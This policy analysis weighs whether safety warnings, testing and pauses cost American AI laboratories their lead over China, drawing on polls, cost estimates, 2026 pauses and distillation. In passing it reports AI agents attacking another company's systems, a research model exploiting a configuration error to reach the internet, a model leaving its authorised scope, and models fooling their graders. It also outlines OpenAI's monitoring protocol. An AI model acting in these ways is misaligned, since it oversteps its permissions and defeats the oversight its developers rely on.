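| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Stopping | Not passed | Incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
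| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Limiting pace | A proposal | The same incidents |

Before the events of 2026, warnings led to compulsory reporting at most. In an earlier essay, Amodei recalled how hard it had been to persuade most policymakers of "anything other than a laissez faire attitude" before AI's radical effects had arrived. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore asked only for transparency laws and similar measures that would prepare for later action. This is partly why the state laws are modest.

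Events then changed what people asked for. Amodei said he went from asking for transparency to asking for binding tests because of Mythos, a model whose hacking ability disrupted the cybersecurity industry. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for pacing. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill after models from three companies broke their developers' safeguards. Later that month, all three companies signed the Accord, with its clause against unintended hacking.

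The warnings still influenced the response to the incidents. The Accord's outside evaluators resemble the embedded ones that Amodei had called for 17 days earlier, and he has noted the similarity. Someone frightened by the July attack but unaware of the debate about losing control might have asked only for better network security. The incidents seem to have made politicians willing to act, and the warnings seem to have supplied many of the proposals, but nobody can measure how much each contributed without a comparable country that had only one of them. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a partial exception, since Amodei said that no incident had caused it, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

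The table also points to a simpler explanation than either, which is that who holds office appears to matter more than how strongly anyone warns. Biden and Newsom made reporting compulsory when there was little evidence of danger, while Trump kept everything voluntary after hundreds of agents had attacked another company. Warnings also provoked resistance. In December 2025, after California had passed its law, Trump signed an order against what the White House called an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" in the states.

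Washington has kept frontier models off the market only once, when it briefly banned two Anthropic models in June 2026. It was worried about their cybersecurity safeguards, a much more specific concern than catastrophe. That same month, the administration ruled out compulsory licensing. The administration dismisses talk of catastrophe, but it was willing to block models over concerns about misuse.

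If governments respond to incidents and visible capabilities rather than warnings, the United States would face nearly as much restraint even if laboratories stopped warning of catastrophe. For example, the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's computers would have become a political problem even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

### The survey behind "propaganda money"

Sacks's main evidence that warnings influence voters is that 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw more benefit than harm in AI, a gap he blames on "propaganda money." Bove traces the figures to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The institute published them in its 2025 *AI Index*, using a poll that the research firm Ipsos ran in 32 countries in spring 2024.

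Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The question is not about catastrophe or regulation, so someone who fears extinction could agree because today's products are useful, and someone else could disagree because of a bad chatbot at the bank. Ipsos also polled online and cautions that its respondents in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The true gap could therefore be smaller than 44 points, though there is probably still a gap.

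Sacks's explanation fits the results from other countries poorly. Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) were almost as positive as China, while Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) were close to the United States. For his explanation to hold, American donors would have to have made the Dutch pessimistic too. Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism is lower "in Western countries" generally. Differences in economic growth or trust in institutions could produce the same pattern without any campaign.

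The trend over time is harder to interpret. On the same Ipsos question, American agreement rose from 35% in early 2022 to 39% in 2024, even though the extinction statement and the open letter were both published in between. But the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. That is the best evidence in the polls for Sacks, because the warnings of spring 2023 fell within those eight months. But ChatGPT also spread during that period, giving millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI system. After nearly three more years of warnings, the figure was little changed at 50% in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article that collects several polls.

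Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a message. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then asked what worried them. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Participants in general worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

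So Sacks is right that messages about catastrophe can change attitudes. The experiments do not show that the change affects how anyone votes or that it lasts, since participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. The results also make it doubtful that such messages explain most of the public's distrust, because people worry more about other things. Adelstein likewise told Roytburg that most people's fears are "not the ones the billionaires talk about" but cheating, bias and lost jobs.

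### What the public objects to

Polls collected in a Common Dreams article also suggest that Americans worry about AI's effect on their finances, although the article argues for resistance to AI and its selection may favour unflattering results. In a Harris poll in May, 80% of Americans wanted the government to fund programmes to help workers change jobs. Quinnipiac found that only people earning $200,000 or more thought AI did more good than harm in daily life. One would expect that income divide if people were worried about wages and bills rather than extinction, which would affect rich and poor alike.

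Opposition to data centres is the form of public hostility most likely to reduce the United States' lead, because it can limit compute directly. Gallup found in spring 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. At Davos, Sacks connected his "fit of pessimism" to Sanders's call for a moratorium on building them. But the complaints are mostly local. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, reported in 2025 that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. It listed electricity bills, water use, noise and property values among their reasons. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, has also called for limits.

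Sacks's warning about 1,200 state AI laws has a similar weakness. That figure is close to the number of bills legislators introduce, most of which fail. In 2025 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100 measures that became law, on subjects including deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. Only a handful of statutes address catastrophe. Companies may find the rest burdensome, but legislators would still worry about faked pornography if the heads of AI laboratories stopped talking about loss of control.

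Slow adoption by businesses has even less to do with warnings of catastrophe. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Kathryn Bonney and colleagues (2024) used a large Census Bureau survey to ask American firms why they were not using AI. The most common answer was that AI did not apply to their business. Many firms have probably changed their minds since, but a firm that sees no use for AI will not adopt it, whether or not anyone warns of catastrophe.

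Sacks could still reply that the fears reinforce one another. Sanders wants both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and a voter angry about an electricity bill may find opposition to data centres more respectable when scientists say that AI could kill everyone. Pollsters could test this by asking opponents of data centres to rank their reasons before and after a prominent warning. Existing polls show that the public dislikes AI mostly for reasons people can see in their own lives, and those reasons would remain even if the laboratories stopped warning of catastrophe.

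## What safety measures cost American laboratories

Even if warnings about catastrophe lead to restraint, they handicap the United States only if that restraint sets American laboratories back enough to matter relative to their lead. The two sides usually measure the setback differently. Supporters of safety rules compare the cost of testing a model with the cost of training it, and testing comes to a tiny fraction. Opponents count months, as Sacks did when he said that "every month counts". Testing also uses chips that could otherwise be training another model.

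### Alexander's estimate of 1%

In November 2025, Scott Alexander, a blogger who considers advanced AI a serious danger, estimated the financial cost of safety testing in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test publicly available models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

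People who work at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, so he settled on 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he understood to be what safety advocates might ask for next.

Alexander put America's compute advantage over China at tenfold. If safety rules raise the cost of training by a fraction *x*, a fixed budget buys 1/(1 + *x*) as much training. A 2% increase would cut the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, and a 10% increase would cut it to about 9.1-fold. Even at 10%, American companies could still train far larger models than Chinese ones. He concedes that ten burdens of 10% each might change the outcome of a close race. Compounded, they would cut the advantage to about 3.9-fold.

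Nearly all of these inputs are guesses, and the 1% is based on conversations with an unstated number of people. But the tests would still be cheap even if the guesses were far off. The AI blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025. Alexander's $25 million is about a third of 1% of that.

His allowance for future demands is much weaker. One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that verifying the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on the compute in any single training run, at the level of the last generation of models. Such a cap becomes more restrictive with every chip a company buys. A laboratory that doubled its compute could use only half of it on its largest run, which is a far heavier burden than paying for tests.

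### What developers spend

Firmer figures for the burden of the laws themselves are hard to find. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both call for evaluations of abilities that could cause a catastrophe, but neither sets a minimum number of evaluators or weeks of testing. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models also require evaluations and incident reports, but do not specify how many people must do the work.

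Developers have disclosed little about their safety budgets. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes safety efforts as "resource-intensive" but does not disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

A law adds costs only when it makes a company do something it would not have done anyway. Zvi notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release and bring in outside testers. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He means this as a criticism, but it suggests that SB 53 requires little more than paperwork from Anthropic. Embedded evaluators appear to be more expensive. Zvi writes that laboratories have found it costly and awkward to give outsiders an employee's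 access because they have intellectual property to protect.

The figures for compute are better. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. If Anthropic had done no safety research that week, its other research could have had about 6% more compute. The true safety share may be higher, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capabilities equally.

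OpenAI has reported a larger overhead. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began running automated detectors on its most capable models whenever they used tools during training or testing. More powerful systems investigate suspicious activity, and staff have 30 minutes to check for a false alarm before they are expected to stop the run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model rather than to adjust its internal numbers. If we assume for illustration that monitored inference took half of a laboratory's compute, the overhead would be 10% of the total. That is ten times Alexander's estimate for testing, and would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.1-fold if Chinese laboratories did nothing similar.

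### From money to months

Cost figures like these barely reflect delays. Suppose a finished model has to wait a month for an agency's approval. The evaluators and lawyers cost almost nothing compared with a training budget of billions, but the company loses one seventh of a seven-month lead, which is within Sacks's range of six to nine months. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the research institute Epoch AI puts open models only about four months behind closed ones, and a month's delay would use up a quarter of that lead.

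Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a compute overhead of *x* sets a laboratory back by *T* × log₁₀(1 + *x*), where *T* is the lead from a tenfold advantage.

| Added cost of training | Compute advantage left | Time lost if tenfold is worth one year | Time lost if tenfold is worth two years |
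|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 days | 30 days |
| 20% | 8.3-fold | 29 days | 58 days |

By the same formula, a month's delay is as damaging as a 10% to 21% rise in the cost of training. So Alexander is right that the price of tests hardly matters, but an approval gate could matter even if it were almost free to run, as Sacks argues. The conversion is rough, because Alexander's one to two years is longer than most estimates of the actual lead. That difference suggests that Chinese laboratories partly make up for their shortage of compute in other ways.

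It also matters whether a delay accumulates. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new generation of models every six months. If each model waits a month for approval while the engineers are already building the next, every launch is a month late, but the lag doesn't grow. If the engineers have to wait a month before starting the next generation, the lag grows by a month each time and reaches six months after six generations.

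The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose would be a cumulative delay, because it would hold up work on the next model. Engineers could keep working with older models during the wait, so each generation would lose less than the full 60 to 90 days. The loss would be larger the more the new model would have sped up their work, and that speedup is growing as AI does more of the research.

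### Delaying a release and delaying development

Laboratories often have a new model for months before releasing it. A participant in the forum thread *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* estimated that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic still became one of the leading laboratories, although nobody can say how many customers it lost by waiting.

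A company that delays a release mainly loses sales. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. If that share held in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion, new models were earning about $4.5 billion a month. A month's delay would cost less than that, since many customers would keep paying for the older model. Zvi notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could absorb the loss without shrinking its next training run. A company with less money might have to spend less on training.

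Safety measures also disadvantage the country as a whole, because American businesses and the armed forces get new models later. Chinese laboratories that would copy those models also have to wait.

A delay in development harms the lead more than a delay in release, since it leaves the laboratory without a better model even in private. Published comparisons with China do not separate the two kinds of delay, because they rank only the models that outsiders can use. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, cites people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI who say both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped. If they are right, a laboratory that holds a model back reduces its measured lead without losing any progress.

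### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work in 2026, so the argument about delay has some real cases. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining work project by project.

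For two weeks, OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, and the company later said the run had restarted on 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

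In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause evidently did not prevent OpenAI from launching another model, GPT-6 Sol, which it unveiled on 22 September, two days into the pause, according to Freedom Bunker's chronology.

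OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The decision delayed a product, but it is unclear whether it slowed research. A month later, Zvi was looking ahead to version 6.2.

Anthropic's largest acknowledged loss came from holding back Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate. In his November essay, he calls what Anthropic has given up in such decisions its "commercial lead", which other American companies can take as easily as Chinese ones can.

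During the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It then delayed pretraining its next frontier model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller experiments continued and would make up for only part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Those 100 are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but a larger share of its technical staff.

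Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also delayed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing continued. According to the article, the company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop a stronger one.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker replied that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Tech Trenches makes the better objection that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement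 there would carry legal risk.

There is little evidence of how the pauses affected later models. In November METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At double speed, a laboratory that stopped for six weeks would still make nearly 1.8 times its former yearly progress, though each week's pause would lose twice as much progress as before. METR measured overall speed, so its finding does not show how fast Anthropic would have gone without interruptions. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

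Comparisons with China don't establish how much the pauses set American laboratories back either. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, ranked 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, Freedom Bunker reports. An opponent of pauses could blame them for the narrow gap, but the previous Kimi model had already come close to the best American ones in July, before the pauses could have had much effect.

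A few short pauses at two companies could hardly show clearly how much safety measures slow American laboratories. Launch dates move by weeks for ordinary reasons, and nobody knows when OpenAI would have released its models without the pauses. AI was also taking over more of the research during the pauses, which would hide a small delay. The companies chose what to stop, so they may have picked the work they needed least. OpenAI also lost some of its time to repairing a failure in its own security, which it might have had to do even if it had no concern about catastrophe.

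Voluntary pauses are also weak evidence of what compulsory ones would do. While Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The national lead depends on whichever American laboratory is ahead, so when one company stops, another can take its place within months. A law that stopped all of them at once would prevent that.

### Safety work that improves the product

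Some safety work would be worth doing for commercial reasons alone. A model that learns to fool its grader could be dangerous once it is powerful, but it already writes poor code, because it passes the tests without solving the problem. When OpenAI builds graders that are harder to fool, its models become safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began largely as alignment research. It later helped turn raw text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for.

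Other benefits go to people outside the laboratory. While OpenAI was testing its defences during the September pause, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, which made the internet safer but did not speed up OpenAI's next model.

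Anthropic says in its prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. It also warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not adopt similar limits, as Yeni Şafak reports. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers a slowdown possible, not that one has happened.

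### Rules on developers and rules on users

Alexander's estimate covers only rules on the few companies that train frontier models. He thinks rules on everyone who uses AI could do far more damage, and gives Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as an example. By his account, a school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions must assess every year whether the system discriminates. It must also notify the people affected and let them appeal.

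The difference is how many organisations have to pay. Suppose such an assessment costs $10,000, an invented figure. If a million organisations each needed one every year, they would spend $10 billion a year, 400 times what Alexander allowed for testing at a laboratory. The greater loss would come from small organisations that decided not to use AI at all. A lead in compute cannot make up for that, because better models are of little use to a country whose hospitals and factories avoid them. Alexander expects China to compete hardest in this area, by putting slightly weaker models to work sooner.

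Opponents of regulation often point to Europe. One reader of Astral Codex Ten blamed the EU's AI Act for the weakness of European AI, and another asked how anyone could separate its effect from the economic and cultural conditions that hold back European technology in general. European companies were already well behind when the act came into force in August 2024. The act also imposes duties on both developers of general-purpose models and organisations that use AI in areas such as hiring, so even if it has held Europe back, the rules for frontier developers may not be the reason.

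## Would China take the lead if American laboratories slowed?

Sacks and Bessent talk as if Chinese laboratories would maintain their pace while American ones slowed. Whether Chinese laboratories could do so depends on how far behind they are now and how much of their progress comes from American work.

### How far behind Chinese models are

People who quote a lead in months usually mean how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese laboratories will need to reach today's American level, and any estimate of it relies on guesses about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research. The handicap argument concerns the forward-looking gap, but nearly every published figure is for the backward-looking one.

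The most thorough figures come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch and Google DeepMind, describes a statistical model that does this by estimating the difficulty of every test and the ability of every AI model together, so researchers can compare two models that were never given the same test. Using its index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that 7.4-point gap equals a little over six months of progress.

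Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models is an average since January 2026 and covers models from any country. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so China's lag was probably shorter in 2026 than in earlier years. Britain's AI Security Institute found the same trend, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But a lag that is short in months can still be wide in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. Epoch's four months corresponded to a gap of eight index points, which the best models would normally take almost seven months to gain.

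Sacks's June 2026 estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead is rough. In August 2025 he had said that the United States was "maybe three to six months" ahead, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, so by his own figures the lead had grown.

Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* reached a very different conclusion, that the performance gap had "effectively closed", as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports. Stanford used Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 there and ByteDance's scored 1,464, a difference of 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). The percentage means little because Arena's chess-style scale has an arbitrary zero point, but a 39-point lead on that scale implies that people would prefer the American answer about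 56% of the time. That is close, but Arena measures what people like in a short exchange, where a weaker model can often do just as well.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Chinese laboratories tend to rush to release their models, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

American models lead in the most recent figures. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article suggests that a lag of three to six months in September could grow to nine. However, Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in ways that hurt Chinese models, and another ranking earlier that month put the same Kimi model less than a point behind GPT-6 Astra.

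### Kimi K3

The strongest recent evidence that China could overtake the United States is Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. Axios reported that it also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text in general and cost roughly 40% less.

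Although K3 led at a popular commercial task, it trailed at hacking, which governments fear. A joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker in this area than the latest American frontier models, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*.

A Chinese model can hurt American companies without being the best. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argues that many customers may prefer a near-frontier model that costs less and runs on their own machines. That would weaken American laboratories' power to set prices and, eventually, the case for spending so much on data centres.

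Moonshot came this close with K3 while Washington required no licence to release a model, though it did briefly ban two of Anthropic's. K3 is therefore better evidence of how quickly a follower can close in than of the dangers of regulation, which Sacks presented it as a warning about. Moonshot may also have relied on American technology. Anthropic has accused it of distillation, and others have accused it of training partly on restricted American chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

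### How drafting works

ChinaTalk takes the term drafting from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and keeps pace with less effort. In AI it covers every way in which a follower gains from a leader's progress. The best-documented is distillation, which works roughly like this:

1. An American laboratory trains a model by reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of trial and error.
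2. The laboratory sells access to the finished model over the internet.
3. A Chinese laboratory sends the model millions of prompts, sometimes through resellers that hide who the customer is, and saves the answers.
4. The Chinese laboratory trains its own model to imitate those answers, then improves it with further reinforcement learning.

Imitating a stronger model takes far less compute than reinforcement learning because it skips most of the trial and error. American developers now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

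As that case shows, laboratories also distil their own models, and the practice is much older than the present dispute. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper on it by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique". American companies object when rivals distil their models without permission, which they call adversarial distillation.

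Anthropic's figures suggest that Chinese distillation of its models has grown quickly. In February 2026 it attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese laboratories, about 13 million of them to one company, MiniMax. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba. Anthropic, which made the accusations, is the only source for these counts, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

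Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new training data and environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and cheaply months later. ChinaTalk imagines two identical laboratories, one of which buys its data a few months late at a tenth of the price, gets the same results and has money left over. Published research, gossip and espionage also help followers.

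Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and argues that a regular cycle of copying explains this better than independent invention does. But two countries whose compute grew at the same rate would also stay a constant distance apart, even if neither copied the other. Brookings replies that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese technical papers. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, objects to accusing China as a whole of distillation, because Anthropic's February report named only three laboratories.

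The institute's politics are close to Trump's, but its argument poses a problem for Sacks. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models as much as the institute says, they could not keep up their speed without new American models.

Copying is also a poor way to overtake the leaders. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with little compute can innovate faster than rivals with more, replicate their innovations, or use their models. Only the first gives it a real chance of passing them, though catching up makes it easier to pass them later. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. He banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because, according to Chinese media, distillation could narrow the gap but would make it hard to "truly surpass" the leaders (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*). Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

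### The compute arithmetic

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how many months Chinese laboratories gain by drafting behind American ones, and ChinaTalk based its December 2026 analysis on the result. IFP starts with the gap in compute. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch measures.

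ChinaTalk admits that evidence on distillation is scarce. Saif Khan, a Washington researcher, has likewise estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation. But he has also written for IFP, so his estimate may not be an independent check.

This calculation uses IFP's numbers. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings and gives a 13-month lead before drafting, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall to eightfold and their lead before drafting to 9.75 months. After drafting, 3.25 months would remain if it still recovered 6.5 months, or about 4.9 if it still recovered half of the lead.

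| Compute given up | Advantage left | Lead before drafting | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12-fold | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

Halving American compute makes the American delay, *d*, 3.25 months. The Chinese delay, *c*, is zero if drafting keeps its full value and about 1.6 months if it recovers half. The zero in the table is too pessimistic, because drafting must lose value at some point before a laboratory draws level and has nothing left to copy.

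The table's figures also apply only if the cut happens once and compute then grows equally fast in both countries. If American compute were instead capped at a fixed level, Chinese laboratories would gain another 3.25 months on American ones each time they doubled their own compute, before accounting for drafting.

The lead gained from each doubling of compute is uncertain. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute can match a model once the compute needed to build one as good has fallen sixteenfold, so the lead depends on how fast that requirement falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate from past models. The requirement halves every 2.9 months under one way of averaging the data, close to IFP's 3.25, and every two months under another.

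At two months per halving, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth only eight months. Drafting would then account for just 1.5 months of China's catching up, and an American slowdown would do little to slow China. Halving American compute would shorten the lead by two months instead of 3.25, leaving about 4.5 months. So the conclusion that the United States could halve its compute and stay ahead does not depend on IFP's exact figure. It could still be wrong. Epoch AI warns that different assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

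ChinaTalk is not convinced that Chinese laboratories use their chips better than American ones, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. China has produced important advances in efficiency, but American laboratories can adopt them too.

### Limiting development or delaying release

ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two policies. One limits inputs to development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. The other lets laboratories keep building but makes them spend longer safety-testing each finished model before releasing it to the public.

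Limits on compute slow the American laboratories themselves. They still release models, though weaker ones than they otherwise would, and Chinese laboratories can copy each one as soon as it appears. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under this policy, but not all of it.

Holding models back affects China more directly. If an American laboratory finishes a model and keeps it private for six months, its own researchers can still use it to build the next one, while Chinese laboratories have to copy something older. Suppose copying is worth about six months to them. They would lose roughly six months of new material, and American development would hardly slow. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the true gap would hold steady and might even widen.

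Public rankings could still suggest that China had taken the lead. While American laboratories held back new models for testing, a Chinese model might match or beat every American model on the market, and Sacks could cite the rankings as proof that testing had put the United States behind. Some customers might also switch, although ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American laboratories gave up would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Theft would become more rewarding, since Chinese laboratories would have no other way to learn from an unreleased model.

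Testing models before release protects the lead better than pacing does, but it is a weaker safeguard against loss of control. Release tests can catch a dangerous model before criminals get hold of it, but by then the laboratory is already running it. The July attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI exercise, and a later release date would not have prevented it. Pacing is meant to address the danger from models that laboratories run before release.

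### Defences, chips and automated research

American laboratories are trying to stop distillation, and success would change how a slowdown affects their lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says that its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

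Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around these defences. Chinese resellers offer access through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning helps least in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. The customer can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese laboratory can also check copied code by running it, so the laboratory doesn't need to know how the American model arrived at it.

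If the defences worked completely, the lead would grow towards 13 months by IFP's numbers. American laboratories could then give up half their compute and still be 9.75 months ahead, which is further than they are now. But an American slowdown would no longer delay China, and holding models back would bring little extra benefit, because Chinese laboratories would have stopped depending on new American models.

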